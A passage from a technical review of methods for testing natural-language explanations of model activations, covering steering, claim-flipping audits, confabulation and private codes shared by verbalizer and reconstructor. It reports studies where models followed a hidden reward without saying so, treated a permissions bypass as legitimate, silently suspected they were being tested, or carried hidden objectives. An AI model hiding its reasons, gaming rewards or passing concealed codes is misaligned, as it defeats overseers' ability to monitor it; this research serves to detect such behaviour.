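A substitution test can also use an edited explanation. In an explanation that the model plans to write "rabbit", for example, a researcher can change the word to "mouse", reconstruct an activation from the edited text, substitute it into the model, and see whether the model writes about a mouse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". They took the explanation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Then they reconstructed both versions and used the difference:

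Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Steering adds a direction to the original activation. At α = 0.5, where the added vector is half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Direct patching replaces h with the reconstruction of the edited explanation, rescaled to h's original length. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the model's rhyme planning, it consistently produced "mouse".

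Steering can work where patching fails because it keeps the original activation, including everything the explanation left out. It adds the difference between the reconstructions from two texts, and subtracting one from the other cancels errors they share. That difference only has to point in a useful direction, whereas in patching the reconstruction has to work in place of the activation.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a model usefully despite poor reconstruction. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to a written solution to a mathematics problem, at 35 points where the model was about to question its own work. Each explanation ended with a prediction of the coming text. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continued, and averaged the 35 differences into one direction.

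Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Yet the NLA's FVE was only 0.304 on this kind of text, compared with 0.632 on web and chat text. The explanations also contained invented details, such as a quoted sentence that did not appear in the solution. These details were in both the original and edited versions, so most of their effect should have cancelled out.

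Vitenko did not test whether the activation's own explanation was needed. Two handwritten texts, one about doubting an answer and one about carrying on, might have produced an equally good direction. If so, the result would be evidence that the reconstructor can turn English into useful vectors, not that the verbalizer can describe activations.

### Does the edit have to match the activation?

The rabbit experiment has a related weakness. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse" many times, so the added vector may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a second experiment that avoids it.

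In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Explanations of the activation at the formula's last character were then edited to say that even numbers were penalised. The difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original explanations, averaged over five explanations, was used to steer the model. It gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. The edit changed only "reward" to "penalty", so it couldn't have worked by promoting the word "odd".

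This is better evidence that the model uses information about the reward at that position. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal link but question whether the explanation reveals a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The edit could have the same effect on a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

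The setting was also fragile. How often the model gave even numbers depended heavily on the size of the reward, and the behaviour did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The competition mathematics study included a control that these experiments lacked. The researchers looked for explanations that revealed why Gemma-3-27B made a mistake. In the best case, the problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, and the explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, an unrelated class whose smallest member is 561. When the researchers changed the explanation to describe the real problem and steered Gemma with the difference, it gave the correct answer, 6.

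They then tested 65 problems that looked suitable for this kind of correction. The edit made for a problem corrected its answer in 11 cases, and an edit taken from a random other problem did so in 10. Gemma seemed to be close to switching answers on many of these problems, and almost any edit could move it to the right one.

Sixty-five problems may be too few to detect a modest benefit from the matching edit. But the result shows that a single success is weak evidence when the model has a good chance of changing its answer anyway. A random change to the activation would rarely make a poem end in "mouse", so that outcome is more informative than a switch from one plausible answer to another. In the reward experiment, the outcome was a choice between odd and even, so comparison with other vectors is essential. A random vector is a weak control there, and a better one would be the reward-to-penalty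 edit applied to explanations of an unrelated prompt.

### Predicting behaviour from the text

The tests so far all use the reconstructor. We can also test the explanation's words directly, by checking whether someone who reads them can predict what the model will do.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' five evaluations move in this direction. The Opus 4.6 NLA came first on four of them despite its lower FVE. Graders looked in the explanations for information such as the user's occupation. However, the team expects that a language model would do well on all five just by reading the original input. So the evaluations can compare NLAs, but they can't show that an explanation adds anything to the transcript.

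*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) supplies that comparison. Its system, CHIVE, finds surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations by sampling 30 responses to each prompt and flagging unexpected patterns. To test what causes the behaviour, an AI agent tries a series of edits to the flagged prompt, samples 30 new responses each time, and records how often the behaviour occurs.

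In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asking how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some runs, Opus could also use a tool that reads activations. When that tool was the NLA, Opus could request explanations for up to 32 token positions at a time, up to five times.

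The table gives AUROC scores for Gemma on 1,294 edits. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen edit that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predicting model | Transcript only | Transcript and NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

The NLA did not help any of the three and made Gemini much worse. Activation oracles and SAEs did not help either. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and with more tool calls or token positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.71 for their Gemma NLA, so a fairly good reconstruction score did not make the explanations useful for this task.

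The explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. But adding the hints to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they seem to have repeated what the transcript already showed.

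Individual explanations did change Opus's predictions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. In one conversation, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The explanations contained the same idea at every token and nothing about decompiling, so Opus correctly concluded that Gemma would make the mistake without the surrounding code. In another, Gemma looked up the channel of a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations were about famous streamers, not the default setting, and Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

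CHIVE tests one fairly demanding use of explanations. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a model with a hidden objective, NLAs did help an AI agent find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model to have a narrow quirk makes unusual concepts appear in its activations, which an auditor can notice because they are absent from the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt, and the difficult part is working out which one.

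NLAs might also be useful for suggesting ideas to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this with four findings from the original NLA paper, describing only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asking for five possible causes. For every finding, the cause identified with the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. A statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that view. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment on the prompt or the activations supports them.

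### What the model's output can hide

An activation may contain information that doesn't affect the tested output. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and NLA explanations named the language well before the model switched to it. At those earlier tokens, a reconstruction that lost the language might have left the next few predictions unchanged. It would then have scored well on the substitution test despite lacking the most important fact. Using a wider range of prompts reduces this risk but can't remove it, because nobody can test every situation where the model might use the information.

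Effects at later tokens are easier to include, by adding up the divergence over several later positions. When Gurnee replaced one GPT-2 activation, the gap between the SAE error and random error was still visible over the following tokens, and its size depended on the layer. This method keeps the text fixed, but in real use a single different word can change everything the model writes afterwards. Sampling complete responses, as CHIVE does, captures those changes but takes more compute.

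A bad reconstruction may also change the output only slightly, because information about the text often exists at several positions and later layers may recover the lost information from other tokens. This makes the failed patching experiment in Opus 4.6 hard to interpret. The reconstruction may have lost the plan to write "mouse". Or it may have contained that plan, but the model relied on a copy of the "rabbit" plan elsewhere or had already used the "rabbit" plan in an earlier layer. Replacing the same activation with the mean would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model still wrote "rabbit", it didn't need that activation for the rhyme, and any reconstruction would have passed the test there.

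The opposite problem arises when a reconstruction damages the output for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The Qwen NLA's reconstructions of competition mathematics shared an error in their average direction. If the model is sensitive to that direction, even an accurate explanation would get a poor substitution score. Repeating the test after applying a correction to the average, estimated on other texts, shows how much of the damage comes from the reconstructor's bias.

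If the reward were the KL divergence instead of the squared error, the reconstructor could learn to produce vectors that lead to the right prediction through different computations in the later layers. Researchers who train SAEs on output divergence guard against this by also penalising differences between the activations at later layers. The same comparison is useful when testing a reconstruction, because if the output probabilities match but the activations two or three layers after the insertion do not, the model has probably reached the same answer in a different way. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al.) reports that better scores on the standard proxy measures for SAEs do not reliably bring better practical performance, which is a good reason not to rely on a single measure of output either.

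## Testing whether the text itself is true

Even after every correction to the vectors, a nearly exact reconstruction would not show that the explanation is true, because the text affects the score only through the reconstructor. To test whether a claim is true, we have to either change it and score the explanation again or check it against something other than the reconstruction.

### Deleting a claim

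Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor responds differently to true and false claims. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the checkable claims in each explanation and judge whether the text supported them. Then they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA wrongly stated that the text referred to a chronicle called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", but this claim still conveys that the passage is about Korean history.

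These are averages, and the results for individual texts were noisy, so the team considers the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims. Two other signs were useful in practice. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and a claim about the last token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of the preceding tokens. But this repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could repeat a mistake.

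### Flipping a claim

Deleting a claim from an explanation removes more than the detail being tested. If an explanation names a Korean king and we delete that claim, we also remove a hint that the text is about Korea. If the error then rises, we can't tell which of the two removals caused it. Naming a different Korean king instead keeps the hint and changes only the detail.

Dingeto tests claims in this way. For a claim c in an explanation z,

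Δ(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c flipped)

where r̃ is the floor-normalised score. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. The test covered 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA about web text, where the explanations had an average score of 0.84.

| Threshold | Grounded claims |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

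At the middle threshold, the reconstruction depended on only about 32 of the 1,517 claims.

The result depends on the quality of the edits. Dingeto tried two language models as editors. One made valid edits only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The final audit used the other model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time, and discarded the invalid ones. Masking the claim's words with neutral filler needs no editor, and it agreed almost perfectly with flipping about which claims were grounded.

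An explanation can score 0.84 even when hardly any of its details matter. Dingeto changed whole explanations to find out what the score depends on.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Most of the score evidently comes from the text's general meaning. The large drop after shuffling shows that a list of topic words isn't enough, although the reconstructor may also handle scrambled text badly.

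### Why so few claims were grounded

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that the reconstruction depends on. In a related control, Dingeto appended possible topics to an explanation and ranked them by score. The ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be 7 or 8%, which is still low.

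Repetition could make the test miss more. In the explanation of the rhyming couplet, "rabbit" appeared repeatedly. Changing only one mention would probably have moved the reconstruction very little, even though the explanation depended on the rabbit. Changing every statement of a fact together would avoid this problem.

Many of the details also seem to be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered only about 6% of specific facts from it after correction for chance. For 316 false claims, Dingeto applied the model's output layer to the activation and checked whether the correct word was among the 50 ranked highest. It was there 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA describes and 10.1% of the time at the last layer tested.

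A low grounding rate can therefore have two causes. If the activation contains a fact and the explanation gets it wrong, better training might help. If the activation lacks the fact, the verbalizer should leave it out, because even with better training it could only guess.

Dingeto tried two ways of directly rewarding the verbalizer for grounding, that is, for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the reward, but results on the separate flip test did not improve. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

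### False wording that the reconstructor relies on

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto found this in a small artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. A program generated stories by filling in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained a small language model on the stories, then trained an NLA on the model's activations taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

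In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94.

| Claim in the explanation | Truth | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle (not yet read) | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead (not yet read) | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. The claim that mattered most was that Mia paints, but the model had not yet processed any text about painting, so the activation could not have contained that information.

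Dingeto calls such wording a private code. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so "market" can come to signal some property of the activation that has nothing to do with markets. These codes appeared in all five runs with the standard method. In those runs, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

An independent reconstructor exposes a private code because it never learned that code. Dingeto trained one without any of the audited NLA's explanations and repeated the flip test. In the parts of the explanation that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, which they would not have done if the new reconstructor were merely worse.

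For a full-size NLA, one candidate that takes little extra compute is a copy of the reconstructor saved after the warm start. This copy was trained on Claude's summaries but not on anything the verbalizer wrote. Its scores will be lower overall, so the comparison should be between true and false claims rather than between total scores.

### Do full-size NLAs use private codes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for steganography, the hiding of information in text that seems to say something else, and found little. They paraphrased the explanations of their Claude NLAs, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Two other changes, rewriting the explanations to be coherent and summarising them in two or three sentences, lowered the FVE a lot, but both remove information.

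Blasi Núñez and colleagues add some evidence that NLAs use words in their ordinary sense. In word-analogy tests, they found that the mapping from activations to text had a compositional structure, which an arbitrary code would not need to have.

The paraphrase and translation tests are good evidence against codes that use spelling, punctuation or exact phrasing, but much weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found. If a reconstructor has learned to treat "market" as a sign of a forest, it may well do the same with "bazaar" or "marché", because it starts as a language model that represents these words similarly. A verbalizer that always swapped "honest" and "deceptive" could also pass a translation test. The two results are therefore compatible, and only an independent reconstructor tests for both kinds of code.

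Denamganaï tested two released NLAs with a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer, using it to rank true accounts of a conversation against slightly altered ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another NLA family did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better with the explanations when the accounts kept their original wording, so it and the verbalizer seem to share some private conventions. Ranking accounts is a less direct test than flipping claims, and neither reconstructor ranked them well.

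Private codes are probably a smaller problem in the released NLAs than in the artificial stories. Each blank in a story template has only 8 to 20 possible values, so a word can easily be given a new use. A full-size reconstructor starts with an ordinary understanding of English, and the training penalises the verbalizer for drifting from its original style. But pretraining alone doesn't guarantee that an NLA will avoid private codes. When Dingeto trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 48% of the words it stated were grounded but only 6% were true.

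### Confabulation can increase with the score

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, training should gradually remove the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, but the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat.

Lek and colleagues found that it rose when they retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. The "assertion risk" is the share of claims that the source contradicted or did not support. Another judge, which saw only the explanation, counted writing defects such as repetition, unfinished sentences and conflicting statements.

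They combined the two measures in an index that starts at 1 after the warm start:

I = ½ × (assertion risk / initial risk + writing defects / initial defects)

Over training, this index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Two quantities that both rise during training will usually be correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Writing defects also seem to account for most of the rise in the index. They roughly doubled or more, rising by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation to around 1.5, while assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points to around 80%.

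The explanations also became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge a question about a text, along with either the matching explanation or the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the right answer about 2 to 3 times as much probability with the matching explanation as with the other. Within a few hundred training steps, that ratio rose to between 3 and 11.

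One example suggests how false claims can be informative. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. Qwen's NLA gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader would learn that the text gives someone's real name, and the endings of the last two may convey part of its spelling.

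In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, assertion risk ranged from 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates may overstate the problem a little, since a correct statement about the model's own processing would presumably count as unsupported because it isn't in the source text. But most of the errors shown in the papers are clearly made-up claims about the text.

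### Starting from false explanations

In a more drastic test, researchers changed what the NLA learned during its warm start. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with the same method. For one, Claude wrote its usual summaries of the source texts. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the texts.

| | Normal summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
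| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training had made the second NLA slightly more truthful and the first much less truthful. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, at 0.61, but the text supported 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details.

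Training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. In another run, the researchers ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," and the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement can help if it varies with the activation.

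The similar scores have two possible explanations. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only false statements, and that may have been enough to make the scores similar. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, Claude's false statements may have depended on the source text in regular ways that the reconstructor learned to decode. Scoring each NLA's explanations with the other's reconstructor would help decide between these possibilities.

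The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Still, an FVE of about 0.7 doesn't guarantee that even a tenth of an explanation's claims are true.

### What the best reconstructor can learn from a text

Lek and colleagues derive the best score that any reconstructor could achieve. Let H be a random activation of length 1, z an explanation and u the reconstruction, which also has length 1. Many activations could have led the verbalizer to write z. Let μ(z) be their mean, weighted by how likely each one is given z. The expected squared error is then

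E[‖H − u‖² given z] = 2 − 2 u · μ(z)

The reconstructor can choose only u, and the dot product is largest when u points in the direction of μ(z). Hence

lowest possible error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

and the highest possible mean cosine is ‖μ(z)‖. Without any text, μ is the mean of all activations and the best cosine is √A, as it was for the mean-direction baseline. An explanation can improve on this only by narrowing the possibilities to activations whose mean is longer.

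Some information doesn't do that, as in the earlier example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right.

| Explanation | Possible activations | Mean | Best cosine | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Left, right | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| "Up or right" | Up, right | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Both explanations rule out two of the four possibilities, but training on this score does not reward a verbalizer for writing "horizontal", even if that is the most accurate explanation it could produce.

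The formula also shows why the score doesn't depend on whether the text is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an activation given z depends on how common that activation is and how often the verbalizer writes z for it, not on what z means in English. If the verbalizer writes "market" for stories set in a forest, the best reconstructor will map "market" to the average of the forest activations and score well.

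### What Flow-NLA changed

Flow-NLA, the denoising method that Lek and colleagues developed, gives credit for the information that the mean loses. Its reward adds up the errors in the predicted noise over a range of noise levels, from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation:

R = −½ ∫ (squared error in the predicted noise) dλ

Here λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and the integral runs from −8 to 8. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about 0.69 higher than an uninformative text. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the expected gain for an explanation that halves the number of possibilities.

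| Target model | Assertion risk, ordinary NLA | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, ordinary NLA | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The explanations were about as useful as before. Accuracy on questions about the source text changed by less than one percentage point for each model. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved for Gemma and got worse for the other two models.

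Flow-NLA mostly prevented confabulation from growing but did not remove the confabulation that the warm start had introduced. At least three in five claims still lacked support in the source. The new reward depends on which activations lead the verbalizer to write a given text, so consistent false wording can still earn a high reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported claims. They don't show why confabulation grew less, and they note that they ran the methods somewhat differently, which limits what one can attribute to the objective alone.

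### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is not limited to errors about the source text. They distinguish identifying an activation (picking it out from others) from characterising it (describing what it does in the model). A witness can describe a suspect's shirt well enough for the police to find the right person without knowing what the suspect did. Similarly, a reconstructor needs only enough information to find the vector.

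"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase helps explain how the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a reconstructor recovered only the concept of Texas from each phrase, both would get the same score.

On this view, the deletion test measures how close a claim is to the source text rather than whether it is true. Deleting a related false claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, although both were equally false. True claims may matter most only because they tend to be closest to the text. The deleted claims were also all about the source text, so the test did not cover claims about what the activation does.

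An activation's content and its role often overlap. If an activation encodes a plan to end a line with "rabbit", a description of the plan both identifies the activation and explains its role. The reconstructor also began as a copy of the target model, so it interprets words like "reward" and "penalty" in their ordinary senses. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues swapped those two words, the reconstruction changed enough to alter the model's choice of numbers. A false description of an activation's role will therefore often produce a worse reconstruction.

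Independent evidence has also confirmed some descriptions of the role that information plays in a model's computation. Opus 4.6 once reported 491 as the result of a calculation, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer. A separate method, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, also found that the model had computed the answer beforehand and attended to it more strongly than to the tool's result.

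Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptive words can change a reconstruction, but reply that the score measures only that change. In each successful case, the evidence about the role came from intervening on the model or tracing its features. This seems right, and it is enough to show that no reconstruction score can prove such a description true. It doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend treating explanations as hypotheses to test by other means.

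Explanations are harder to check when no other test is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, which they cannot observe directly. They graded explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. On ten of sixteen evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts contained an explanation that mentioned such a suspicion. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced it. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the rate in the expected direction.

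These checks show that the explanations track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation encoding how artificial the prompt looks, or how much it resembles a benchmark, would respond in the same way even if the model had no belief about being tested. This objection applies somewhat less to steering than to rewording the prompt, because steering leaves the text unchanged. But the steering vector came from comparing a prompt that mentions testing with one that doesn't, so it may contain more than a belief about being tested.

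When researchers can check what caused a behaviour, the explanations often leave it out. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, then reran them without the hints to see whether a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Explanations also almost never stated the cause in the prompt-editing experiments on ordinary conversations. So if an explanation doesn't mention a cause, that is weak evidence that the cause was absent.

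Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately. An auditor would edit each claim about the activation's role, then reconstruct the activation from both the original and edited explanations. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The test is easy to run because an NLA already includes the reconstructor, but it needs unrelated edits for comparison, as the competition mathematics study showed.

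### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

A true claim may still be uninformative about the target model, because the verbalizer is also a language model and can draw on its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested two earlier methods for putting activations into words. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that usually has no special training.

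The first test was whether earlier benchmarks required the activations at all. When asked for facts such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% from reading the text alone. LIT also averaged 64% with the activations, and Patchscopes averaged 38%.

Next, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies, which the verbalizer had never seen. When the attributes fitted common associations with the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT was right 3% of the time. When the names and attributes were invented words, neither method got any answers right, although the target model had learned the attributes.

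They also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A verbalizer that only translated activations should have failed, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, since the verbalizer had learned only a few possible values for each attribute, but the target had never encountered those values.

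Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, whose verbalizers train on a different task. NLAs have the same weakness in principle, and it is hard to notice because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, with the same knowledge. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a model with a hidden objective, the NLA sometimes named a fictional Oxford study from the model's training. The NLA's own training data didn't mention the study, but the team had built the NLA from the audited model, so the verbalizer could have taken the study from its own weights rather than from the activation.

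The risk is greater when the target has changed since the NLA's training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA loses little FVE when applied to a lightly fine-tuned version of its target, so a good score may not show that the target has learned facts the verbalizer doesn't know.

Some evidence suggests that NLA explanations can reveal more than the text does. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Li and colleagues recommend this comparison with the text alone, but it doesn't show where the inference took place. The activation might contain the book's period, or only its old-fashioned style, from which the verbalizer worked out the period.

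### Checks that bypass the reconstruction

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding truth directly. They added 50 steps at the end of training in which a language model compared each explanation with the source text, rewarding verifiably true claims and penalising false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Most other abilities stayed about the same, but the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had added to the activation. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. The judging model can only check claims against the source text, so this reward doesn't directly encourage correct descriptions of processing in the model being explained.

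A probe can check a claim against the activation instead of the text. Dingeto compared this check with the reconstruction score on Pythia-160M. In the test, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with one absent from the source. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but when the adversary chose the false word that kept the score highest, the drop was only 0.022.

The probe's performance depended on how Dingeto had trained the target model. In one version, extra training kept 64 chosen words readable from the model's activations. A probe on that version ranked true words above the adversary's false ones 95% of the time. On a comparison model without this training, it did so 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The training did not help with words outside the chosen list. A probe of this kind can therefore verify a claim only if someone anticipated the claim and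 trained the model to keep the relevant words readable.

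## One case scored by each method, and the order of checks

Cosine similarity and a substitution test can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when activations have just three coordinates. In this invented example, every activation has the form (3, ±1, ±0.2), and the four combinations of signs are equally likely. The first coordinate is the same for every text. The second is 1 for texts about law and −1 for texts about cooking. The third is 0.2 if the model is about to answer "yes" and −0.2 if it is about to answer "no".

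The target is (3, 1, 0.2), a text about law with the answer "yes". Three explanations of it lead to different reconstructions:

- P mentions neither the topic nor the answer, and the reconstructor returns the average activation, (3, 0, 0).
- Q has the right topic and the wrong answer, (3, 1, −0.2).
- R has the wrong topic and the right answer, (3, −1, 0.2).

A later layer uses only the answer coordinate and multiplies it by 10 to get a logit, which sets the probability of "yes" rather than "no". The target's logit is 2, so the model answers "yes" with probability 0.88.

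| Score | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.947 | 0.992 | 0.801 |
| FVE, if the same kind of error occurs for all four activations | 0 | 0.85 | −2.85 |
| Centred cosine | undefined | 0.923 | −0.923 |
| Whitened cosine, on the two coordinates that vary | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original output, in nats | 0.33 | 1.52 | 0 |

From best to worst, the cosine ranks them Q, P, R, and the model's output ranks them R, P, Q.

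### Which question each score answers

The plain cosine measures how closely the whole reconstruction points in the target's direction. The constant coordinate contributes 0.896 to the cosine for both Q and R, although it carries no information about the text. A reconstructor would get P's 0.947 by always returning the mean direction, whatever the explanation.

The centred cosine measures whether the reconstruction differs from the average in the right direction. The topic has 25 times the variance of the answer, so getting the topic right is almost enough for a high score. P has no centred cosine because subtracting the average from it leaves zero. P's FVE is 0, and the other reconstructions rank in the same order by FVE as by centred cosine.

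Whitening gives the topic and the answer equal weight. Q and R each get one right and one wrong, so both score 0. The whitened score measures how well an explanation covers everything that varies, however small the variation is.

The divergence shows whether the model still behaves the same way, which depends on what the later layers use. If the later layer used the topic instead, with a logit of twice the topic coordinate, the divergence would be 0 for Q, 0.33 for P and 1.52 for R, and would agree with the cosine.

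CKA measures whether similar activations have similar reconstructions, so it needs a whole set of reconstructions. A reconstructor that always errs like Q reverses the answer coordinate, and one that always errs like R reverses the topic coordinate. Both reversals preserve the pattern of similarities among the four activations, so both reconstructors get a CKA of 1.

None of these scores establishes that the words are true, because they would all stay the same if the verbalizer and reconstructor both swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

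The example proves that the cosine and the divergence can rank two explanations in opposite orders, but not that they often do, because the numbers were chosen to produce a reversal. A real model's output depends on many directions, and a reconstruction that is closer overall may usually be closer along the directions that most affect the output. Researchers could measure how often reversals occur by generating several explanations for each of many activations and counting the pairs that the two measures rank differently.

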